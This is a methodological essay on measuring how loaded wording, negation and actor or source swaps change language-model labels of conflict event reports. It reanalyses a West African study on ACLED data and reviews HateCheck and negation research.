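All these calculations assume that the tested texts represent the ones the tester wants to draw conclusions about. Choosing texts on which models already disagree violates that assumption, because those texts tend to be close to a decision boundary.

Suppose an archive contains 900 clear reports and 100 difficult ones. Models disagree on 90 of the clear reports and 80 of the difficult ones, and the tester uses only those 170.

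| | Clear reports | Difficult reports | Whole archive | Reports with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate under framing | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 21.5% |
| Flip rate under controls | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 10.5% |
| Excess flip rate | 3 points | 20 points | 4.7 points | 11.0 points |

Selecting reports this way more than doubles the excess flip rate. Subtracting the control rate does not remove the bias, and neither does testing more reports selected the same way.

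Selecting reports on which models disagree can also distort a comparison between models. If four prompted models and two fine-tuned ones label the reports, most disagreements may come from the prompted models' mistakes. The selected reports would then be hard for the prompted models but possibly easy for the fine-tuned ones. Muki and Owolabi examined the models' stated reasons for 20 reports that had low ambiguity scores but drew different labels from the models. Low ambiguity should make flips rarer and disagreement should make them more common, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

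A random sample from the archive avoids the problem. A tester who wants additional difficult reports can sample them separately and weight each group's flip rate by that group's share of the archive. In the example, 90% of 5% plus 10% of 40% gives the true rate of 8.5%.

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for using language models to screen scientific papers, objects to binomial intervals such as Clopper–Pearson because the abstracts in a collection are unlikely to be independent and similar. This is a good objection when the texts are hand-picked, but a weaker one when they are a random sample from a defined archive, because random selection justifies the interval for that archive. The interval may not hold for other texts. For example, one calculated from a random sample of Nigerian reports from 2024 may not hold for Sudanese reports from 2026.

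An interval also depends on whether the tester wants to generalise beyond the reports tested. *New Report*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. If a classifier always gives the same output for the same input and the tester cares only about the 20 reports tested, the flip rate is known exactly. The intervals in this section are for the flip rate on similar reports that the tester has not seen.

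They also apply to only one way of running the model. Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature just to make results less noisy, because this changes the behaviour being measured. Testing at temperature zero makes sense if the monitor will use the classifier at that setting.

### What to report

The following details let a reader interpret a flip rate and compare it with others. The entries continue the example of 200 reports, assuming that 7 flipped under both edits.

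| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Counts | 30 labels flipped under the framing edit, 10 under the control and 7 under both |
| Denominator | All 200 reports, including the 50 that the classifier first labelled wrongly; no unusable answers |
| Controls | One neutral edit per report, matched in length and position |
| Direction | 22 reports moved into Violence against civilians and 5 moved out |
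| Interval by text | Excess of 10 points, with a 95% interval of 5.2 to 14.8; each report describes a different event |
| Selection of texts | Random sample from a named archive and period |
| Number of tests | One main comparison, chosen in advance, and seven exploratory ones |
| Model version | Exact model name and release, with the full prompt |
| Decoding settings | Temperature zero, one answer per text, one text per batch |

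Testers should also publish a file with every original text, edited text and predicted label, so others can recalculate the flip rate with a different denominator or group the reports by event.

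## A test on conflict reports from Nigeria and Cameroon

The most direct test of whether loaded wording changes an event label is Muki and Owolabi's West African study, presented in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They report in the abstract that condemning phrases changed up to 66.7% of labels in Cameroon and 34.2% in Nigeria, while the two models fine-tuned on ACLED records were largely robust. The counts behind those percentages, which can be worked out from the paper's tables, support a narrower claim than the abstract makes.

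### The set-up

Muki and Owolabi drew 1,000 events per country from ACLED's records for 2020 to 2024, half involving state actors and half involving non-state actors. They gave all six models the written note on each event. AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA chose ACLED's label for 94% to 97% of the events, and the four prompted models did so for 62% to 79%.

The framing edits used only about 20 events per country. Muki and Owolabi wanted events with a clear correct label, so that a flip would indicate a fault in the model rather than a doubtful case. They gave each event an ambiguity score from 0 to 1. The spread of the six models' labels made up 35% of the score, low confidence 25%, differences in confidence between models 20%, and wording typical of borderline cases between Battles and Violence against civilians 20%. Events scoring below 0.3 counted as low in ambiguity.

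They then made eight types of edit, along with neutral controls, and ran every model on every version. The models always produced their most probable next token, and the software forced the prompted models' answers into a fixed format, so unusable answers should have been rare.

The model tables give percentages without the number of texts, but readers can calculate that number from the confidence intervals. For example, an upper limit of 8.8% for zero flips requires 40 texts. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of labels that changed for Cameroon, then for Nigeria.

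| Edit | Texts per model | AfroConfliBERT | AfroConfliLLAMA | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegitimation | 40 / 38 | 0 / 7.9 | 5.0 / 10.5 | 10.0 / 18.4 | 17.5 / 23.7 | 32.5 / 26.3 | 37.5 / 34.2 |
| Legitimation | 20 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 | 5.0 / 15.0 | 20.0 / 5.0 | 15.0 / 5.0 | 10.0 / 5.0 |
| Intensity | 24 / 42 | 0 / 2.4 | 12.5 / 0 | 0 / 2.4 | 33.3 / 11.9 | 25.0 / 2.4 | 29.2 / 23.8 |
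| Provenance | 60 / 57 | 0 / 0 | 5.0 / 10.5 | 6.7 / 7.0 | 10.0 / 7.0 | 16.7 / 5.3 | 36.7 / 14.0 |
| Negation | 13 / 13 | 0 / 0 | 7.7 / 0 | 7.7 / 15.4 | 23.1 / 23.1 | 23.1 / 23.1 | 30.8 / 23.1 |
| Actor substitution | 45 / 30 | 0 / 0 | 6.7 / 0 | 11.1 / 6.7 | 11.1 / 20.0 | 13.3 / 0 | 11.1 / 16.7 |
| Action substitution | 21 / 36 | 0 / 5.6 | 14.3 / 11.1 | 14.3 / 8.3 | 9.5 / 16.7 | 23.8 / 0 | 33.3 / 11.1 |
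| Removal of place names | 34 / 34 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 5.9 | 14.7 / 0 | 0 / 2.9 | 11.8 / 5.9 |
| Neutral controls | 15 / 19 | 0 / 0 | 13.3 / 5.3 | 6.7 / 5.3 | 26.7 / 10.5 | 13.3 / 0 | 13.3 / 5.3 |

OLMo and Mistral flipped more often under condemning phrases than under any other edit, in both countries. AfroConfliBERT kept all 257 of its labels in Cameroon. Most of the percentages are based on very few flips, though. Mistral's 13.3% on the Cameroonian controls, for example, is two labels out of 15.

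### One report behind the 66.7%

The abstract's figure for Cameroon is the flip rate for the phrase "violating human rights", which changed four of six labels. These labels apparently come from six models that each labelled the same report once.

The counts also suggest how this happened. Each model classified 40 condemned texts for Cameroon: 19 with "unprovoked", 19 with "using excessive force", one with "violating human rights" and one with "without justification". Most likely, 19 reports received both common phrases and a twentieth received both rare ones. If so, the same six models also classified that twentieth report with "without justification" added, and only one changed its label.

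Muki and Owolabi give a 95% interval of 22.3% to 95.7%, which is very wide even though it treats the six models as six independent pieces of evidence about the phrase. Because the test used only one report, it can't show whether the phrase would have the same effect on another.

The 34.2% for Nigeria is the flip rate of a single model, OLMo, over two phrases and 19 reports. The 66.7% for Cameroon is a different kind of figure, and comparing the two makes the Cameroon labels look about twice as likely to flip. OLMo's own flip rates are 37.5% for Cameroon (15 of 40 labels) and 34.2% for Nigeria (13 of 38).

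Other words in the study have the same problem. Ten of the 16 words and phrases listed for Cameroon, including "engaged", have only six results each.

### Why the two countries look different

The evidence for framing sensitivity is stronger in the Nigerian reports. "Unprovoked" changed 24 of 114 labels and "using excessive force" changed 22 of 114, while the neutral controls changed 5 of 114. In the Cameroonian reports, the two phrases changed 19 and 17 of 114 labels, and the controls changed 11 of 90. Muki and Owolabi found that both phrases had significant effects in Nigeria but neither did in Cameroon. They conclude that the same words affect the models' labels differently depending on the country.

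The counts do not support that conclusion. One result can be significant and another not without the difference between them being significant. The difference between 24 and 19 flips for "unprovoked" could easily be chance (p = 0.40, even if all the results were independent). The control rates differ more, at 4.4% in Nigeria and 12.2% in Cameroon. The difference between the two excess flip rates, 16.7 and 4.4 percentage points, has a p-value of 0.06 on the same generous assumption.

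Pooling the four prompted models makes the similarity clearer.

| Edit | Cameroon | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Condemning phrases | 39 of 160 (24.4%) | 39 of 152 (25.7%) |
| Justifying phrases, such as "in self-defense" | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| Neutral controls | 9 of 60 (15.0%) | 4 of 76 (5.3%) |

Condemning phrases changed about a quarter of the labels in both countries. Their added length alone is unlikely to explain why they caused more flips than the controls, most of which don't make the text longer. The justifying phrase "in self-defense" adds about as much length as the condemning phrase "using excessive force", but justifying phrases changed far fewer labels.

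The condemning phrases may still have added information. "Using excessive force" gives some information about what the soldiers or police did, and a reader might infer that the victims were unarmed. But "unprovoked" gives much less information about the act and was just as disruptive.

### What survives correction

Muki and Owolabi compare each edit with the controls separately for each model and country. In Nigeria, only two of the 48 comparisons are significant, those for Mistral and OLMo with condemning phrases (both p = 0.022), and in Cameroon none is. Neither Nigerian result remains significant after correction for 48 tests, because the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the second-smallest p-value is 0.002. Correcting for only the six Nigerian tests of condemning phrases would raise the limit to 0.017, still below 0.022.

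Mistral and OLMo may still have been affected, because a test with 38 condemned texts and 19 controls can miss quite large effects. OLMo's true rate on similar reports could be anywhere from 20% to 51%.

The word-level tests have more statistical power because they pool all six models. After a Bonferroni correction for the 16 words listed in each country's table, "unprovoked" and "using excessive force" remain significant in Nigeria, and no word does in Cameroon. "Violating human rights" has a p-value of 0.005, above the corrected threshold of 0.003. The true number of tests was larger, since the listed intensity words account for only half of the Cameroonian results in that category.

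The calculations for both Nigerian results also treat the 114 labels from 19 reports as independent. For "unprovoked", this gives a p-value of about 0.0002, which would rise to about 0.04 if the within-report correlation were 0.5. The second value is probably too high, because the controls used the same reports and a paired analysis would remove some of the noise. In Nigeria, all six models flipped more often under condemning phrases than under their own controls, so it is unlikely that one odd model produced the result. In Cameroon, three models flipped more often, two flipped less often, and AfroConfliBERT never flipped.

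The evidence on intensity words is much weaker. "Brutally" changed 11 of 42 labels in Cameroon, from seven reports, and its p-value of 0.045 is not significant after any correction. Across all intensity words, the flip rate was 16.7% in Cameroon, compared with 12.2% for the harmless control edits, and 7.1% in Nigeria, compared with 4.4%. Those gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Llama's flip rate in Cameroon was 33.3%, but the control edits changed 26.7% of its labels there. OLMo may be an exception, since it produced 10 of the 18 Nigerian flips.

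### Reports that the models already disputed

The 20 or so reports per country were almost certainly ones on which the models already disagreed. Muki and Owolabi analysed the models' stated reasons on the top 20 low-ambiguity events where models disagreed, and they print the number of flips for Cameroon: 44 for Llama, 48 for Mistral and 68 for OLMo. Adding up the flips behind the Cameroonian percentages, controls included, gives exactly the same three numbers. (Gemma's totals differ by one. AfroConfliLLAMA's are 11 and 19, a discrepancy that the paper doesn't explain.)

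The paper also lists 20 disputed events for each country, with every model's label for the unedited text. Comparing these labels with ACLED's shows how unusual the selection was.

| Model | Cameroon: accuracy on all 1,000 | Cameroon: correct on the disputed 20 | Nigeria: accuracy on all 1,000 | Nigeria: correct on the disputed 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroConfliBERT | 94.3% | 20 | 97.2% | 18 |
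| AfroConfliLLAMA | 96.4% | 19 | 97.0% | 16 |
| Gemma | 61.8% | 10 | 65.4% | 4 |
| Llama | 68.8% | 13 | 78.5% | 13 |
| Mistral | 69.9% | 9 | 79.3% | 12 |
| OLMo | 66.2% | 6 | 76.0% | 11 |

OLMo misclassified 14 of the 20 Cameroonian reports before any edits, so some of its flips may have corrected a mistake. AfroConfliBERT classified all 20 correctly. On six of those reports, both fine-tuned models matched ACLED and all four prompted models were wrong. All six describe strategic developments, such as soldiers defusing a bomb or militants looting food, and the prompt named that category without defining it. The selection of reports therefore favours the fine-tuned models.

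However, the selection does not make every report hard for every prompted model. In nine of the 20 Nigerian reports, five of the six models matched ACLED and only Gemma disagreed. The selection probably raises the flip rates, but by an unknown amount.

An ambiguity score that relies on confidence can make a disputed report look clear when the models are overconfident. One of the Nigerian reports describes youths clashing with police during a burial procession, and the six models split evenly between Riots, Protests and Violence against civilians. If the score measures the spread of labels relative to the widest possible spread, that split adds only about 0.21, and the report stays below 0.3 as long as the models are confident. In all 40 listed events, at least one model gave its label a confidence of 1.0.

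Gemma labelled 19 of the 20 Nigerian reports as Violence against civilians, so condemning phrases could move only one more report to that label. Yet it flipped seven times. Assuming two phrases per report, at most two of those flips were towards Violence against civilians and at least five were away from it, the opposite of what one would expect condemnation to do. OLMo gave that label to only three of the 20, so most of its flips could have been in the expected direction, but the published figures don't show whether they were.

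Several of the edited texts must also have been strange. Seven of the 20 events in Cameroon are strategic developments, and "unprovoked" and "using excessive force" were each added to at least six of them. In one of the seven, 11 militants surrendered to the army, and in another, civilians fled because they feared retaliation. Adding "using excessive force" to a report of looting is less strange, but it suggests that the looters attacked someone, which could make Violence against civilians the correct label.

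### What the confidence figures measure

The "confidence shift" is the excess flip rate in the tables of words, but in the tables of models it is the average change in confidence, and the values are far smaller. For example, condemning phrases changed 37.5% of OLMo's labels in Cameroon but lowered its average confidence by only 0.42 percentage points.

The prompted models wrote this confidence as a number in their answers. Muki and Owolabi also prompted them for six "logits" that add up to 1. Logits are normally the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, but here the model writes them too. The "raw softmax probabilities" that the paper mentions for these models therefore appear to be written answers. The six numbers could still have shown whether a phrase moved confidence from Battles to Violence against civilians, but the tables report only the average.

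These written confidence scores are coarse. Each of Gemma's average shifts in Cameroon, multiplied by the number of texts, is a multiple of ten points, which suggests that Gemma wrote only one decimal place. AfroConfliLLAMA's average shift is 0.00 for every type of edit in both countries, even for edits that changed up to 14.3% of its labels, so it probably wrote the same or nearly the same confidence each time.

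The confidence scores are also a poor guide to whether a label is right. In Cameroon, labels to which Llama gave a confidence below 0.8 were right only about 15% of the time. After a standard adjustment called temperature scaling, keeping only the labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 discarded 36% of the reports and raised Llama's accuracy only from 66.5% to 69.0%.

AfroConfliBERT's confidence is a computed probability, and it captures some changes that the flip rate misses. In Nigeria, intensity words changed only one of its 42 labels but lowered its confidence by 3.84 points on average, the largest average shift for any model and edit in that country. Condemning phrases lowered it by 2.10 points. In Cameroon, no type of edit moved it by more than 0.16 points. The Nigerian shifts can't be compared directly with those of the prompted models, but they show that loaded words affect the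 encoder's confidence, usually without changing its label.

### What still stands

The main finding holds in a weaker form. On reports that the six models had labeled differently, condemning phrases changed about a quarter of the labels from four small prompted models. That rate was well above the rate for neutral edits in Nigeria. In Cameroon, the difference was about nine percentage points and could be noise, but condemning phrases also changed about twice as many labels there as justifying phrases did.

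The gap between the most sensitive prompted models and the encoder is also unlikely to be due to chance. If each Cameroonian report received two condemning phrases, OLMo's 15 flips involve at least eight reports and Mistral's 13 at least seven, while AfroConfliBERT flipped on none. Counting each report once, an exact McNemar test gives p-values of 0.008 for OLMo and 0.016 for Mistral. The choice of reports probably exaggerates the gap. The encoder may also be somewhat sensitive to framing, since the intervals for its flip rates of 0% and 7.9% extend to 8.8% and 21.4%.

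None of this gives a flip rate for ordinary reports, so a conflict monitor shouldn't assume that one condemning word in its sources will change a fifth of its labels. Labels can also depend on how the prompt is arranged. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026), reversing the order of the codebook entries in the prompt changed 21.2% of predictions, about the same share as "unprovoked" changed in Nigeria.

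### Other tests of loaded wording

Evaluative wording affected classifiers in the most similar recent tests, but these used different edits or measured different outputs from the West African study. In the FRAGILE benchmark, value-laden stories flipped roughly twice as many decisions as paraphrases did, but the stories changed much more than one phrase.

Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, had a language model rewrite news articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing the facts, and then ran fake-news detectors on the results. The detectors included a fine-tuned RoBERTa and prompted versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The detectors performed substantially worse when the tone changed, and they tended to classify neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake.

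This supports the general finding about tone, but it also suggests that fine-tuning may not always protect a classifier. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite earlier work linking negative sentiment to fake news. A detector trained on such articles could learn to use tone as a shortcut and would then miss false stories written calmly. However, rewriting a whole article is a much stronger intervention than inserting "unprovoked", so we can infer little about single phrases from the size of the effect.

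Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, tested wording changes closer to an editor's ordinary choices. They wrote five versions of a Chinese headline for each of 60 events, half real and half invented, and asked four 2026 models to rate the event's severity on a five-point scale. Compared with an objective headline, emotional wording combined with an approximate number raised the rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, depending on the model, while positive wording lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52. Sensitivity to loaded wording is therefore not confined to the older small models in the West African test.

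A shift of 0.7 points in a rating does not necessarily change a label, and Zhou and Zhang give no confidence intervals that account for how results are grouped by event. Their most useful result for event coding is that the effect of the wording on severity fell by 54% to 80% when the models also saw the body of the article. If the same is true of event labels, a classifier that reads only a brief summary will be more sensitive to a loaded phrase than one that reads the full report.

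The largest recent test for toxicity concerns the word "you" rather than evaluative language. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared Claude Haiku's labels with those of crowd workers on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. Toxicity also appeared to rise with reply depth in Haiku's labels, but not in the crowd's. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of that false rise. When Haiku relabelled unchanged comments, only 2.4% of its flags changed.

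## Negation

Inserting "not" into a report can change the correct label or leave it unchanged, depending on which fact it negates. A classifier can therefore err by changing its label when the remaining facts still support the original one, or by keeping its label when they no longer do. A test of loaded wording detects only the first error, so negation needs a separate test.

### Which words the negation covers

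The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence that it denies. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), understanding a negated sentence requires recognising the negating expression and working out its scope. One of the example reports in Muki and Owolabi's longer prompts illustrates the importance of scope. It describes armed soldiers beating and detaining three civilians whom they suspected of supporting separatists.

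| Edited version | What the text denies | Correct ACLED type |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers beat three civilians but did not detain them | The detention | Violence against civilians, as before |
| Soldiers detained three civilians but did not beat them | The beating | Strategic developments, because only an arrest remains |
| Soldiers neither beat nor detained three civilians | Both acts | None, because there is no event |

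A program that puts "did not" before the first verb would write "Armed soldiers did not beat and detain three civilians", which could mean that they did neither or only one of the two. "The soldiers did not shoot the rider because he was a separatist" can also be read two ways, either that they spared him for that reason or that they shot him for a different one. An ambiguous edit has no single correct label, so the tester should rewrite it until only one reading is left.

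If the negation removes the whole event, as in the last row of the table, the tester can add a "no event" option or leave the report out. Muki and Owolabi negated "killed", "arrested" and "beat" but offered only the six types, so their flip rates for negation mix right answers, wrong answers and cases where no answer was right.

Besides "not", negation can take the form of "failed to", "without" or the prefix "un-", as in "unprovoked". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether a prefix or "not" expresses the negation, so it would be worth checking whether "unprovoked" and "not provoked" flip the same labels.

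Two negations can cancel out. "It is not true that the soldiers did not fire on the rider" means that they fired, so it should get the same label as "The soldiers fired on the rider." But "The army did not deny that its soldiers had fired" also contains two negations, and it does not confirm that they fired. A classifier that only counted negating words would treat the two negated sentences alike.

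Reported denials are harder, because the negation is a claim made by someone in the story. "The army denied that its soldiers had killed a bike rider" tells the reader what the army claims, but not whether the killing happened. The same is true of a quoted "We killed nobody". The labelling scheme in *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025) handles this with a separate judgement for each source, so the killing would be false according to the army and unknown according to the reporter. A codebook that gives each report one label needs a rule for disputed events. If disputed killings count, adding the army's denial should not change the label. If only confirmed killings count, the denial may change it.

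### Two error rates

Once coders have decided which edits change the correct label, the tester can measure each mistake separately. Let $S$ be the pairs whose correct label stays the same and $C$ the pairs whose correct label changes. With $f$ as the classifier, $x_i$ as the original text and $x_i'$ as the negated one,

$$\text{false-flip rate} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq f(x_i')]$$

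$$\text{missed-flip rate} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)= f(x_i')]$$

Suppose a tester negates 100 reports, and the correct label stays the same in 60 and changes in 40.

| Classifier | Flips among the 60 | Flips among the 40 | Pooled flip rate | False-flip rate | Missed-flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the codebook | 0 | 40 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Flips regardless of meaning | 24 | 16 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
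| Ignores "not" | 0 | 2 | 2% | 0% | 95% |
| Overreacts to "not" | 45 | 38 | 83% | 75% | 5% |

The perfect classifier and one that flips without regard to meaning both have a pooled flip rate of 40%. Anyone who treated every flip as an error would choose the classifier that ignores "not", because its pooled rate is 2%.

Background instability raises the false-flip rate, which the tester can compare with neutral controls, but lowers the missed-flip rate, because some labels that should change do so by accident. With more than two labels, a classifier can also flip to the wrong new label, so the tester should report how often the classifier labels both versions correctly.

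### Early findings and HateCheck

Researchers found around 2020 that negation often had little effect on the output of models like BERT. Some of the evidence came from fill-in-the-blank tests rather than from fine-tuned classifiers. Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested fine-tuned models by negating the inputs and correcting the labels by hand. On a task that sorts questions by type, scores fell by only 1.3 to 2.8 points. Negation rarely changes a question's type, since the answer to "What planet is not known as the 'red' planet?" is still a planet. On film reviews, where a "not" can reverse the sentiment, accuracy fell by 7.6 to 12.2 points.

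Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, the best-known test of negation in content moderation. They interviewed 21 staff from 16 organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 3,728 short test cases. Each non-hateful case is a small edit of a hateful one. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it.

They tested two BERT models, each fine-tuned on a different collection of tweets, and two commercial moderation tools, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of cases that each system labelled correctly.

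| Test | Correct label | BERT, 24,783 tweets | BERT, 99,996 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate that negates something positive, such as a group's "lives do not matter" | Hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
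| Counter-speech that refers to hate without quoting it | Not hateful | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Neutral mention of a group | Not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |

SiftNinja labelled nearly everything as not hateful and detected only 9% of the hateful cases overall, so its score of 96.2% on negated hate is not evidence that it handled negation well. The BERT model trained on fewer tweets had the opposite bias and labelled almost four in five neutral mentions of a group as hateful, so its failure on negated hate may have had little to do with negation.

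The clearest evidence comes from Perspective, which usually labelled neutral mentions of a group as non-hateful but labelled 96% of the negated statements as hateful. Phrases like "deserves to die" outweighed the "no" in front of them. These scores date from December 2020 and don't describe current moderation tools.

### Current models on hate speech

Prompted models do much better on the same sentences. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3 mislabelled 37% of the negated-hate cases and Flan-T5 22%, compared with 87% to 96% for the two BERT models and Perspective. Mistral's error rate was also below 23%, but it missed 39% of the hateful cases with slurs, so some of its success may come from a general tendency to label text as not hateful.

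The three models still misclassified between 77% and 94% of the counter-speech that quotes hate, labelling it hateful. The sentence "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" has no "not" to cancel the insult, so the classifier has to recognise that the speaker rejects the quoted words. Reported denials in conflict news have the same structure, which is a reason to test them separately from plain negation.

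*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports HateCheck results from September 2026 for four commercial models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and non-hateful cases, was between 0.953 and 0.966. A model at 0.953 could still have mislabelled 109 of the 133 negated-hate cases if it labelled every hateful case correctly. That is unlikely, since Wang and Song found errors concentrated elsewhere, such as in abuse aimed at individuals. Current models have probably overcome most of the failure that HateCheck exposed in 2020, at least on short sentences that have been public for years and may have been in their training data.

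### Current models on other tasks

The results are worse on tasks that depend on facts. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, tested whether models can identify whether a statement agrees with the information supplied. They used GPT-4o to add one "not" to each statement, reversing the correct label, and kept 1,950 pairs after automatic and manual checks. The table gives accuracy before and after negation on three sets of 400 pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

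| Type of statement | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 76.5% → 55.3% | 59.0% → 52.0% | 44.3% → 27.8% |
| Dialogue | 78.3% → 45.0% | 70.5% → 51.0% | 74.3% → 51.5% |
| Summaries | 66.0% → 51.8% | 59.5% → 51.3% | 56.3% → 46.8% |

After negation, most of the scores were close to guessing. A missed-flip rate, the share of pairs on which a model keeps its answer when the correct label reverses, would be more informative than accuracy. If Llama 3 had ignored every "not" in the dialogue set, its accuracy would have fallen from 78% to 22%, because negation reversed every correct label. It actually scored 45%, so it kept its old answer on between 33% and 77% of the pairs. The two accuracies alone are not enough to narrow that range.

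Seo and colleagues also found that the models tended to label negated statements as hallucinated. Some of those labels may have been reasonable, because a statement such as "He is not a chef" can be true and still be a poor answer to a question about which industry someone works in.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added negations to questions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", and counted how often a model repeated its original answer. They scored each model only on questions it had first answered correctly.

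| Model | Original answer repeated |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% |

The experiment shows that models from 2026 can still give the same answer to a question and its negation. But these figures are not missed-flip rates for classification. Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. There is no similar reason to ignore the "not" in a news report that says police did not arrest anyone.

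### Scale, reasoning and fine-tuning

Larger models were not always better at negation. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT and found them insensitive to the presence of negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* summarises their results as showing that larger models did no better, or even worse, unless they were trained to follow instructions. In Yoon and colleagues' test, Gemma's repeat rate fell from 61% in the smallest version to 37% in the largest, but GPT-5.6 Luna repeated more answers than the largest Gemma.

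Strong general ability seems to help with formal inference. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the models that scored above 90% overall mostly handled negation well, while weaker models varied widely. But even among the strong models, GPT-4o models fell to chance or below on three kinds of argument with negation when the prompt contained no examples.

There is little evidence on whether reasoning before answering helps models handle negation. Seo and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Ye and colleagues, in which negation caused large drops in performance even when models reasoned step by step, but that result predates today's reasoning models. Wang and Song left reasoning at each service's default setting, so the high scores they report can't show whether it helped.

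Fine-tuning works well when negation is part of the task. Hospital software has to distinguish conditions a patient has from those the notes rule out, and the standard training data includes "absent" as a label. In *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.962 on such data and a BERT model scored 0.951, though the Llama model's task was slightly easier because the researchers had dropped one confusing label from it. These scores don't carry over to a classifier whose training texts rarely contain negation. ACLED's records mostly describe events that happened, so a model fine-tuned on them may have been trained on few phrases like "did not kill".

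### Why classifiers miss negation

Röttger and colleagues suggest that classifiers rely too heavily on particular words. The poor scores on reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use for themselves, support this. But both BERT models and Perspective labelled 98% to 100% of harmless swearing correctly, so strong words don't always decide the label. A model can learn that swear words appear in both hateful and harmless text if its training data contains examples of each.

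A shortage of negated examples may be a second cause. Röttger and colleagues recommend adding negated hate to the training data. They note that their two BERT models had the same design but performed differently on many tests. On negated hate, however, the models had similar scores of 12.8% and 12.0%. Both sets of training tweets may have lacked such sentences, or the design may have been at fault. Training one model with and without extra negated examples would help to distinguish these explanations.

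Work on the internals of generative models suggests that they often register the negation but other signals outweigh it. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found components in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that process negation correctly. But attention in the late layers, which carries information between words shortly before the model answers, favoured simple shortcuts. When the researchers disabled this attention, accuracy on negated questions rose greatly. This is stronger evidence than a list of errors because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the result.

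Yoon and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism, in which a negation weakens the model's original answer and promotes an alternative of the same type, such as another city. When they removed an internal signal that the negation produces, the original answer returned in up to 48.6% of the cases they examined in Gemma 3 12B. Zhou and colleagues also found that negation suppresses the original idea, but in their models this was less prominent than building a representation of the whole negated phrase. The two studies therefore disagree about the main mechanism, though both describe negation as competing with the original idea and sometimes failing to override it.

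If suppression has to overcome the original answer, it should fail most often when that answer is strong. Yoon and colleagues found that models did repeat their answers more often when they had been more confident in them. Ordinary flips, by contrast, cluster in reports where the classifier was nearly undecided. If Yoon and colleagues' finding also holds for event coding, a test that uses only borderline reports would exaggerate false flips and overlook many missed flips.

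## Swapping the actor or the source

A tester can change who acts in a report, or who is named as its source, without changing what happens. Testers use the term "actor swap" for edits that reveal different things. Replacing "the military" with "the security forces" substitutes a near-synonym, while replacing "police" with "an unidentified armed group" puts a different party in the event. Adding "according to state media", or putting a party's name in front of a policy statement, changes only the source.

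### When the actor belongs in the codebook

ACLED's event types depend partly on who took part, so some swaps should change the label.

| Edit | Original | Edited version | Correct event type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym | The military shot an unarmed farmer | The security forces shot an unarmed farmer | Violence against civilians, as before |
| Different armed group | Police shot an unarmed farmer | Rebels shot an unarmed farmer | Violence against civilians, as before |
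| Armed group in place of a crowd | Residents beat a man to death | Soldiers beat a man to death | Changes from Riots to Violence against civilians |
| Different victim | Soldiers ambushed rebels | Soldiers ambushed farmers | Changes from Battles to Violence against civilians |
| Source | Soldiers shot an unarmed farmer | State media reported that soldiers shot an unarmed farmer | Violence against civilians, as before |

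Under ACLED's rules, a mob that beats someone to death is rioting, but the same beating by soldiers is violence against civilians because soldiers are an organised armed group. A classifier that ignored the actor would mislabel one of the two reports. Muki and Owolabi point out that when a report doesn't identify the attackers, coders can't be certain that they were an organised group. Replacing "Boko Haram" with "unidentified men" may therefore remove a fact that the coder needs.

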